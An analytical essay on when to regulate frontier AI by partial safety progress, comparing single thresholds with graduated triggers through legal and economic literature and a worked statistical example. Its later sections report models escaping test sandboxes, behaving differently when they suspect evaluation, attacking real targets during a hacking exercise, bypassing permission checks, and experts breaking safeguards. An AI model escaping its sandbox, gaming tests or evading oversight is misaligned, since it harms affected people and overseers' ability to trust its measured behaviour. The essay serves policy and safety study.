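# Timing the Regulation of Frontier AI by Partial Safety Progress: Single Thresholds and Graduated Triggers

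## What a safety milestone is and how a rule can depend on one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A government that wants to regulate it has to decide when to act and what to monitor in order to make that decision. Both are hard because the models improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly and is difficult to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

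One way to handle the dilemma is to write a rule now that takes effect only when some later event occurs. A legislature could, for instance, make safety audits compulsory from the day auditors have a method that works. That event would be a safety milestone, meaning a stated, checkable achievement in making AI safe or in measuring whether it is safe. Some milestones are all or nothing, such as a proof that a system can never take a certain action. Most are reached by degrees. A model's rate of unsafe behaviour in tests might fall from 10% to 5% and then to 1%, and someone has to choose whether the rule should take effect only at the last step or change at each one.

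### The basic terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples when defining frontier AI, but newer models have long since overtaken all three. A law that listed models by name would soon cover the wrong ones, so lawmakers look for a measurable criterion instead.

One candidate is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> a second would take about 300 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days.

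A town's flood ordinance can illustrate the other terms. Suppose the mayor must clear the low streets when the river reaches five metres on the town's gauge. Five metres is a threshold, a level at which the rule treats cases differently. The threshold and the mayor's duty together make a trigger. The town measures the height of the river as a proxy for what it wants to prevent, which is water in people's houses. If the houses flood at six metres, the town has a safety margin of one metre. Because the ordinance has only one level, its threshold is binary. If it also required a night watch at three metres and sandbags at four, it would have a graduated trigger.

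A developer can publish a threshold without a trigger. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety documents, has separate categories for the test result that counts as crossing a threshold and the action that result requires. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was strong on thresholds but weak on required actions, as Holden Karnofsky noted that year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but the company left itself to decide which safeguard applied to which level.

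### Compute, capability and safety progress

Regulators can watch how large a model's training was, how dangerous the model could be, or how good the available safeguards and tests are.

Training size, or compute, is the simplest trigger for a rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes giving systems trained beyond a "risky threshold" of compute closer scrutiny and more testing in advance, so that the regulator does not merely react to problems after release. Compute has the advantage that developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is only loosely connected to danger. Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

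Capability is a closer proxy for harm. The regulator considers what a model can do, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. In principle, a regulator could instead set a risk threshold, based on the estimated probability and size of the harm itself. British nuclear regulators do this. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, they usually require operators to cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to base such decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by capability.

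Safety progress, by contrast, concerns what people have learned to do about the models. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* defines it as the ability "to develop new levels of AI capability safely" and distinguishes it from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast risk. The term "safety milestone" covers achievements of both kinds. A better safeguard makes a given model less dangerous, whereas a better test only helps the regulator judge how dangerous the model is.

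Most existing rules depend on the other two quantities. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the leading developers tie their own safety frameworks to capability, while regulators have used training compute as a stand-in. A rule that depended on safety progress could work in several ways:

- **It could start a duty.** The audit law is an example. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no standardised external audits of developers' safety frameworks existed, so such a law, had it been on the books, would still have been waiting for its milestone.
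- **It could tighten a duty.** A law might at first require developers only to test their models for deception and publish the results. Once a test caught deception reliably, the regulator could require a pass.
- **It could lift a restriction.** A ban on selling a model that knows too much about weapons could end when skilled outside testers had tried hard to extract the dangerous advice and failed.

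Progress on safety can support either stricter or lighter regulation, because better tests make stricter duties workable and better safeguards make restrictions less necessary. Progress can also be lost. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a testing method that met a milestone on one generation of models may fail on the next. A law that took effect because of that method would need a provision for what happens if the method stops working.

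### The question "AI safety milestones?"

Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI policy, stated the idea simply in a forum question titled "AI safety milestones?", posted on 23 January 2023. He said that the best governance interventions depend on technical progress in safety, so governance plans should change when researchers reach a milestone or seem likely to reach one. If a milestone is not all-or-nothing, plans should "adapt based on partial progress". He gave two examples, metrics for "how scary a model's capabilities are" and a tool to determine whether a model is trying to deceive its users or developers, and asked readers to suggest more.

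The post is a few lines long and contains no worked-out rule. Both of its examples are loosely defined measurement tools, and neither would make any model safer. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* says a milestone should be clearly defined, easy to evaluate and directly related to the question of interest. "Have metrics" is not clearly defined, since a laboratory could meet it with any biology quiz.

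One reader answered with examples of achievements that come in degrees, including AI assistants for safety research and methods of "value learning", which means teaching an AI system what people want. The reader observed that value learning can advance in two directions. A method might work well on current models even though people see many holes in the theory, or it might satisfy nearly everyone in theory but need entirely new infrastructure. It isn't obvious which of these methods is further along, and anyone writing "partial progress" into a rule would have to decide.

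The same reader doubted that plans should adapt much, arguing that governance will probably respond slowly and so needs plans that work "when applied broadly and without much awareness of context". One piece of evidence for this slowness comes from a participant quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, who lamented that at least five years of discussion had produced no consensus on the right model of governance. But slowness is also a reason to write conditions in advance. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law can pass it before the milestone is reached, so that no new vote is needed then. Some official or institution must still be ready to judge whether the milestone has been reached, because the legislature cannot settle that in advance.

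Another commenter was more pessimistic, writing that no sign "short of actual catastrophe" would convince policymakers, and that in any world where interventions work at all, their success will not depend on fine details of measurement. Stein-Perlman partly agreed but thought planning for slower worlds was still useful. He explained that he was thinking of metrics more as part of the intervention, written into safety standards, than as a guide to which intervention to attempt.

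The pessimist can cite *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, which imagines a promise from 2020 to halt development if AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or acted with some independence. The essay argues that models have now done or nearly done all of these things, and development has not halted. But nobody had made that promise, so the episode is a poor test of promises made in advance. Developers and governments have also acted without waiting for a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists laws in California, New York and the EU that built on companies' safety frameworks. These examples are enough to refute the claim that only a catastrophe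 can produce regulation, but they are weaker evidence that a government would accept a very costly restriction because of a test result.

### If-then commitments

The best-known conditional rules for frontier AI are if-then commitments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, formulated the request to companies behind these commitments in early 2023, with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano and others, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* by its policy director, Chris Painter. Painter describes a series of escalating red lines, each of which requires stronger security or safeguards when crossed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in *Science* in 2024, and Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* proposes extending them to an agreement between states.

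Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gave it its standard form in his Carnegie Endowment primer: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

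In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) sets out criteria for choosing what he calls a tripwire, the capability in the "if" part of an if-then rule. The capability should have a plausible route to harm, and it should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The possible damage should be very large, with a non-trivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult, because developers can apply easy ones now without waiting for a tripwire. His six candidates cover advice to amateurs on chemical and biological weapons, help to state weapons programmes, much cheaper mass persuasion, help to state hacking operations, faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research itself.

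Finding out whether a model has reached a tripwire is harder than naming one. The ideal experiment would give untrained people a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so the Carnegie Endowment primer lists tests that resemble it less and less closely: laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, trials in which a human expert plays the part of the AI over a chat channel, and written questions about chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind of test at the time. A model that fails the written questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it.

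As models improve, easy tests no longer provide reassurance. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on such a test, developers should assume a strong possibility that it has crossed the tripwire. Developers can also leave a safety margin, which the primer calls a "buffer", by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near.

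Under an if-then commitment, the state of safety research affects what a developer may do only after a model crosses a capability tripwire. The developer may then go ahead only if its safeguards are good enough, and meeting that condition is a safety milestone. Karnofsky's plan for turning these commitments into law contains another such milestone. Companies would experiment voluntarily, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments would regulate once the practices had matured enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years" after 2024.

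He acknowledged that testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability. He also said that the scheme suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents, and that voluntary promises will not in the long run restrain companies that see large commercial opportunities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published policies of this general type by December 2025, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

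Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended that change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He now thought he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to be realistic. He saw a "grey zone" between those two points, in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but nobody can show convincingly that it is high. By his account, Anthropic had spent more than nine months in that zone over chemical and biological weapons. A line at the start of the zone requires costly safeguards that may prove unnecessary, while a line at the end leaves the whole zone without a rule. Karnofsky's answer was to make the commitments more flexible. Another is to place several smaller steps across the zone.

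## One line or several steps: a worked example

Several steps across Karnofsky's grey zone may be better than a single line, depending on how noisy the test is and what each step allows. An invented example can put numbers on both.

Suppose a regulator runs every new model through 500 scenarios in which the model has a chance to do something unsafe, such as deleting a record of its own mistakes. The developer may release the model if it acts unsafely in no more than five. Five in 500 is 1%, so the regulator presumably wants to stop models with a true unsafe rate above 1%, where the true rate is the share of unsafe acts over an endless supply of similar scenarios. Nobody can observe the true rate, and the count from one batch of 500 depends partly on luck.

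### Errors under a single line

Take a worse model with a true rate of 1.5%, which ought to fail the test, and a better model with a true rate of 0.7%, which ought to pass. They average 7.5 and 3.5 failures per 500 scenarios. If failures are rare and independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation to the chance of each possible count. When the average is λ, the chance of exactly k failures is

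P(k) = e<sup>−λ</sup> × λ<sup>k</sup> / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Adding up P(0) to P(5) with λ = 7.5 gives 0.24, so the worse model passes about 24% of the time. The same sum with λ = 3.5 gives 0.86, so the better model fails about 14% of the time.

A developer with the worse model can improve its odds by trying again. It has a 0.76 probability of failing each attempt, so in three independent attempts it passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.76<sup>3</sup>, or about 56%. The developer need not be cheating. It might adjust the model after each failure in ways that don't improve safety, and sincerely believe that the last adjustment worked.

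The regulator can respond by counting every attempt. If it combines the three attempts and allows up to 15 failures in 1,500 scenarios, the worse model passes only about 6% of the time and the better one fails about 7% of the time. The developer can still test versions in private and submit the one that did best, but if the official scenarios are new, luck in the private tests will not carry over.

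These figures probably overstate the test's reliability. Real scenarios are rarely independent. If 20 of the 500 are variations on one trap, a model that fails one may fail all 20, and the count will vary more than the Poisson formula implies. If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the count will be too low however many scenarios the regulator runs.

### Three bands in place of the line

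The regulator could replace the line with three bands. A model with 0 to 2 failures would get full release. One with 3 to 9 would get limited release, say to business customers whose identity the developer has checked. One with 10 or more would not be released.

| | Full release (0–2) | Limited release (3–9) | No release (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse model (true rate 1.5%) | 2% | 76% | 22% |
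| Better model (true rate 0.7%) | 32% | 68% | 0.3% |

Large errors become much rarer. The worse model gets full release 2% of the time instead of 24%, and the regulator blocks the better model about 0.3% of the time instead of 14%. But fully correct decisions become rarer too. The regulator blocks the worse model only 22% of the time, down from 76%, and gives the better one full release only 32% of the time, down from 86%. Both models usually land in the middle band, so the rule's effect depends mostly on what that band allows.

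Suppose limited release permits a fixed fraction of the use that full release would bring. If that fraction is 29%, the worse model gets as much use on average as it did under the single line (0.02 + 0.76 × 0.29 is about 0.24). For the better model, the matching fraction is 79%. Between those two figures, the three bands lead to more use of the worse model than the single line did, and less use of the better one. Below 29%, both models get less use than under the single line, and above 79%, both get more.

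Rationing use is therefore not enough to make these bands beat the single line on both counts. They can do so if the limits remove much more danger than usefulness, for instance by excluding the anonymous users who would do most of the harm while leaving paying customers unaffected. The bands can also be worth having if one large error is worse than many small ones, which is plausible for AI because a developer can cut off a business customer but cannot recall weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

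### The case for one line

A single line is easy to administer. The regulator has one question to answer, the developer knows the consequences in advance, and outsiders can check the decision against the published count. The forum post *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* opposes the usual practice of dividing a continuous quantity into a few blocks. It also acknowledges that more brackets fit the facts better, but that somebody has to write the rules for each.

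A single line may also be harder to renegotiate bit by bit. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling's 2005 Nobel lecture, describes how this works by asking why no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Destructiveness cannot be the full explanation, because by the end of the Eisenhower administration engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. The taboo still covered these small weapons, though some military planners thought it shouldn't. Its defenders talked of bright lines and slippery slopes, and sometimes of the "one little drink" that a recovering alcoholic must refuse. They argued that once an army had used a small weapon, there would be no natural place to stop.

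The argument led them to oppose some weapons for being mild. The neutron bomb was designed to kill people with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings, and they feared that commanders would be tempted to use it and that its use would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. Schelling recalls American arms controllers and energy analysts rejecting, without argument, a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground.

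In his earlier book *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling also argues that enemies who cannot confer have to guess which limit the other side will observe. A limit like "no gas" or "no nuclears" is easy to guess, but a partial limit invites haggling: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

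The 500-scenario test's limit of five failures is hard to defend to a developer with six. Schelling's bright lines separate different kinds of thing, such as nuclear from conventional weapons, or one bank of the Yalu River from the other. Five failures and six differ only in degree. His argument therefore better supports rules such as "do not publish the weights" or "no model may train its successor without human approval" than a number chosen from a range. It also allows steps, provided that each one marks a difference in kind.

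Schelling says that all-or-none thresholds are "often susceptible to undermining", and that someone who dislikes a line may break it when little is at stake to weaken it for later. He cites the suggestion that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, saw the siege of the French at Dien Bien Phu partly as an opportunity to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. A developer could similarly seek an exemption for an obviously harmless model with six failures, then cite that exemption the next year on behalf of a more dangerous model. The nuclear record also doesn't prove that a breach would have ended the taboo, since Schelling says nobody knows whether the tradition could have recovered after a second use.

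Steps may make the rules easier to erode because each concession is smaller. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, part of a series based on a 2003 law review article, discusses the theory that people resist an outright loss of liberty but overlook a gradual one. Moving the top band from two failures to three would attract less attention than abolishing a ban. The same mechanism can also favour safety, because a legislature that would never vote for a ban might add one more duty to a list it has already accepted.

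### The case for steps

Steps let a regulator match duties to risk more closely and act earlier. A model with four failures faces no restriction under the single line, but under the three bands its developer must already check who the customers are.

Adam Kolber, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, made the fullest legal argument for matching of this kind in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*, and applied it to punishment in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). He calls a rule smooth when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. He calls it bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, whereas a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. In Arkansas, a person who sells drugs within 1,000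 feet of a school may face ten extra years in prison. At 1,001 feet the extra years no longer apply, although the seller is hardly less culpable.

Kolber argues that the main theories of punishment call for smooth relationships. If punishment should be proportional to guilt, slightly more guilt deserves slightly more punishment, and much the same holds if punishment should depend on how dangerous the offender is. A bumpy law forces a court to round the right sentence to the nearest available one. Kolber calls the difference "rounding error", and in criminal law it can amount to years in prison.

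The argument is especially strong when nobody knows where the line belongs. In *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021), Kolber imagines having to say which of 100 women lined up by height are "tall", without being told whether the purpose is to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Any answer will be arbitrary. A slightly misplaced line can cause a hugely wrong outcome under a bumpy rule, but only a slightly wrong one under a smooth rule. If the right limit in the 500-scenario test were four failures, a model with five would get full release under the single line when it should get none.

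By this standard the three bands are still bumpy, since they amount to two light switches. A rule closer to Kolber's dimmer would cut the permitted number of users by a tenth for each failure. Nobody would then gain much by disputing one scenario. Under the single line, a developer with six failures could lose its whole product over one of them, so it would have a strong reason to argue that the scenario was ambiguous.

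Kolber accepts that bumpiness can be justified when it makes cases easier to decide, limits officials' discretion or gives people clear notice of what the law requires. He also notes that people might not notice small increases in a sentence, which would then fail to deter them. He treats smoothness as secondary to choosing the right input. If the count of failures is a poor proxy for danger, a rule that follows that count smoothly will still not track danger well.

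Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, take that last point much further. A smooth rule has to rank the in-between cases, and they argue that often no ranking exists. Their example comes from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park and a tight group of six angry people outside a government building might both be borderline crowds. A seventh person makes the small group more of a crowd than it was, but not necessarily more of a crowd than the thousand in the park, even for someone who had rated the two groups equal. Numbers and density both matter, and no formula combines them into one scale of crowdedness. Katz and Sandroni think this is why courts choose all-or-nothing answers and why indices of things like inequality usually disappoint.

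Tests of AI models have this problem too. One model might have seven trivial failures and another only two, one of which was an attempt to copy itself to an outside server. The second model ranks as safer by count, but many people would consider it more dangerous. This is a good reason to distrust a finely graded scale based on the count alone. A single threshold has the same weakness, because the regulator would use the same count to decide which side each model falls on. Katz and Sandroni themselves call the choice between two defensible cut-offs "rather ad hoc".

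Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, is also sceptical about smoothing, partly because some outcomes hardly come in degrees. A sentence either involves prison or it doesn't, and the stigma of a conviction does not shrink in proportion to the offence. Some decisions about AI are similar. A developer can limit a model to any number of customers, but once it has published the model's weights it cannot scale back the release.

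### French firms that stay below 50 employees

French labour law offers evidence of how organisations behave near a sharp line. Many of its rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and some firms stay just below that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost, with data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

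Calculating the cost of the regulations requires knowing how large the firms clustered below 50 employees would otherwise have become. The economists began with a 1978 model by Robert Lucas, in which more talented managers run larger firms. They added the regulations that begin at 50 employees, estimated the model's key parameters from the data, and calculated what firm sizes, productivity and welfare would have been under other conditions. They estimated that the cost of the regulations was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

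The damage to the wider economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall. In an earlier version of the paper, with data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and more than 5% if they could not fall. In both cases, workers lost most and small firms gained.

If a cost of that size can discourage a firm from hiring its fiftieth worker, a developer facing a ban on its main product will surely adjust its behaviour too. The comparison is closest for compute thresholds, because a developer can plan a training run to finish just under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, much as an employer can stop hiring at 49 workers. A developer cannot choose its exact number of failures in a test it hasn't seen. The study is good evidence that sharp thresholds distort behaviour, but only indirect evidence that smaller steps would distort it less,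 because it estimates the effects of an existing threshold without comparing it with a graduated alternative.

### More lines to game, and lines that work in both directions

With smaller steps, a developer gains less by getting around each line, but there are more lines to get around. The better model misses a pass by exactly one failure about 8% of the time under the single line, and misses full release by exactly one failure about 22% of the time under the three bands. Under the bands, its developer would have less at stake in disputing a failure but would more often be one failure short.

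Repeated testing also weakens some lines more than others. If the developer may test three times and keep the best result, the worse model reaches full release only about 6% of the time, so the top line still works fairly well. But the same model escapes the ban about 99% of the time, because it is banned only if it has ten or more failures in each of the three attempts. A regulator that adds steps therefore needs a record of every attempt at least as much as one with a single line.

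Retesting models that are already on sale creates another problem. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes the original five-failure test about 62% of the time. If the regulator tested it every quarter, its legal status would change in nearly half of all quarters even though the model had not changed, so customers could not rely on it remaining legal.

The usual engineering remedy, called hysteresis, is to set different levels for the two directions, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The regulator might withdraw a model at ten or more failures and restore it only at two or fewer. The status of the 1% model would then change in only about 5% of quarters, but the regulator would be slower to withdraw a model that got worse. If a model on sale deteriorated to a true rate of 1.5%, the regulator would have only a 22% chance of withdrawing it at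 each test and would take more than a year on average. With the single line, the regulator would have a 76% chance of withdrawing it at the first test.

The two levels need not be equally far from the original line. A regulator that fears a wrongful release more than a wrongful restriction could withdraw a model at six failures and restore it only at two or fewer. It would then catch the deteriorating model as quickly as it would with the single line, but the 1% model would spend about three-quarters of its time off the market.

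## Measured safety progress in 2026 and how far it can be trusted

The 500-scenario test was hypothetical, but developers now publish real results of the same kind, and some improved a great deal in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported one of the largest improvements. In its tests, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. If a legislature had set a legal milestone of "below 5%" that summer, Anthropic would have met it within months. The law's usefulness would then have depended on what the percentage measures.

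### How often Claude models leave a sandbox

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running commands and editing code. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, describes how the company tests whether its agents stay inside their sandboxes.

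The Siren evaluation gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something that would help with the task outside it, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Nobody tells the model that it may leave the sandbox, and some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weak one so that the model cannot damage real systems.

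The 39% and 3.1% come from a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 5.1%. Siren found a similar fall, but its results depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic records whether a model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use goes beyond any reasonable reading of the task, which it calls misaligned use. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Those newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so they would all meet a 5% limit on misaligned use but exceed the same limit on reaching outside.

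Sampling error cannot explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. If the 1,800 scenarios were independent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way on the first figure and less than one on the second. Overlap between scenarios would widen those margins, but not enough to account for a twelvefold difference. A regulator could not use the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% to rank Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

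Small changes to the instructions also change the result. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most six points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A developer could therefore improve its score substantially by persuading the regulator to change a paragraph of the test.

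The same is true of instructions that developers add when they sell a product. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary made every model at least 68% less likely to reach outside it. Anthropic also gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses and added a check on its actions before they run. With all of these in place, misaligned use by Mythos 5 fell to 0.1%, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. So the same model can score 25.8% or 0.1%, and a law would have to specify whether the limit applies to the bare model or to the product built on it. The product is closer to what customers use, but the bare model matters more if someone steals the weights or a customer leaves out the extra instructions.

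Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training on boundaries may have helped, and that they warn against reading the results as probabilities of misbehaviour in real use. Siren's scenarios are much more tempting than most work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model, says that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model's misaligned-use rate in Siren was more than a thousand times higher. The two figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other and neither can be converted into the other.

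### Models that suspect a test

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal states. An investigator with tools for reading them reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation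 awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The result could depend heavily on that missing estimate. Suppose that awareness also shaped 43% of the runs in the sandbox test and that the model behaved perfectly in all of them, so every failure came from the other 57%. If the two groups of scenarios were equally tempting, the failure rate without awareness would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still a large improvement on 39%. But the model may have become suspicious in exactly the most tempting scenarios, and might otherwise have failed all of them. The rate without awareness would then be 43% plus 3.1%, or about 46%, which is worse than Mythos 5. This second case is extreme, and I think anything like it is unlikely, but the published share of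 aware transcripts does not rule it out.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 96% and the 43% measure different things, because considering the possibility is a weaker condition than acting on it. But when nearly every run involves some suspicion, there are almost no unsuspecting runs for comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

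An accident provided some evidence from outside the simulations. In July 2026 the UK institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

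When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack, which suggests that the model had not mistaken the episode for a game. Newer Claude models attacked less often, in line with the sandbox results, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The newer models therefore behaved better in two different tests, one of them run by an outside body, but it remains uncertain whether they would do so outside testing.

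### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

Test awareness matters less when measuring how well a developer's safeguards stop people from misusing a model. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Testers attack the whole system and record how long they take to get through.

The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the later model's. They had still found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

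In June 2026 the institute's experts took a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single prohibited question about hacking, and two days to extend the method to long tasks carried out by an agent. *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, gives these times and notes that earlier systems had been completely broken within a few hours. The 2026 times don't form a single series with the 2025 comparison, which concerned biology rather than hacking, but both suggest that safeguards take a skilled attacker more effort to break than before.

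The expert time needed to defeat a safeguard helps indicate whom it will stop, which a percentage of failed scenarios does not. A safeguard that takes two days of specialist work to defeat will stop most casual users, though perhaps not a well-funded group. Results from other testers give some idea of how much skill varies. The same commentary reports that a private contest drew 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, but none produced a universal method of attack. One outside firm succeeded at individual tasks, and two others failed entirely.

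Still, the recorded time depends on the testers as well as the safeguard. A better team might need an afternoon, and anyone who obtains that team's working method might need only minutes. Testers also learn from one model to the next, which would tend to shorten the times and hide some of the progress. A law would need to specify the attackers' skill, access and budget, and require another test after release.

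It would also need to count the legitimate requests that the safeguards block, because a developer can make a model hard to misuse by having it refuse everything. The commentary put the rate for Fable 5 at around 5% of ordinary queries. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. If that is right, this is progress that would not show up in the time it takes to defeat the safeguards.

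### Problems with a score and problems without one

AI systems can now reduce some safety problems themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

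Each of the ten failures had a score, so an agent can test methods and discard those that don't work, trying far more than a person could. This is evidence that research on well-defined failures may speed up, though success on small models doesn't show that the same methods work on the largest ones.

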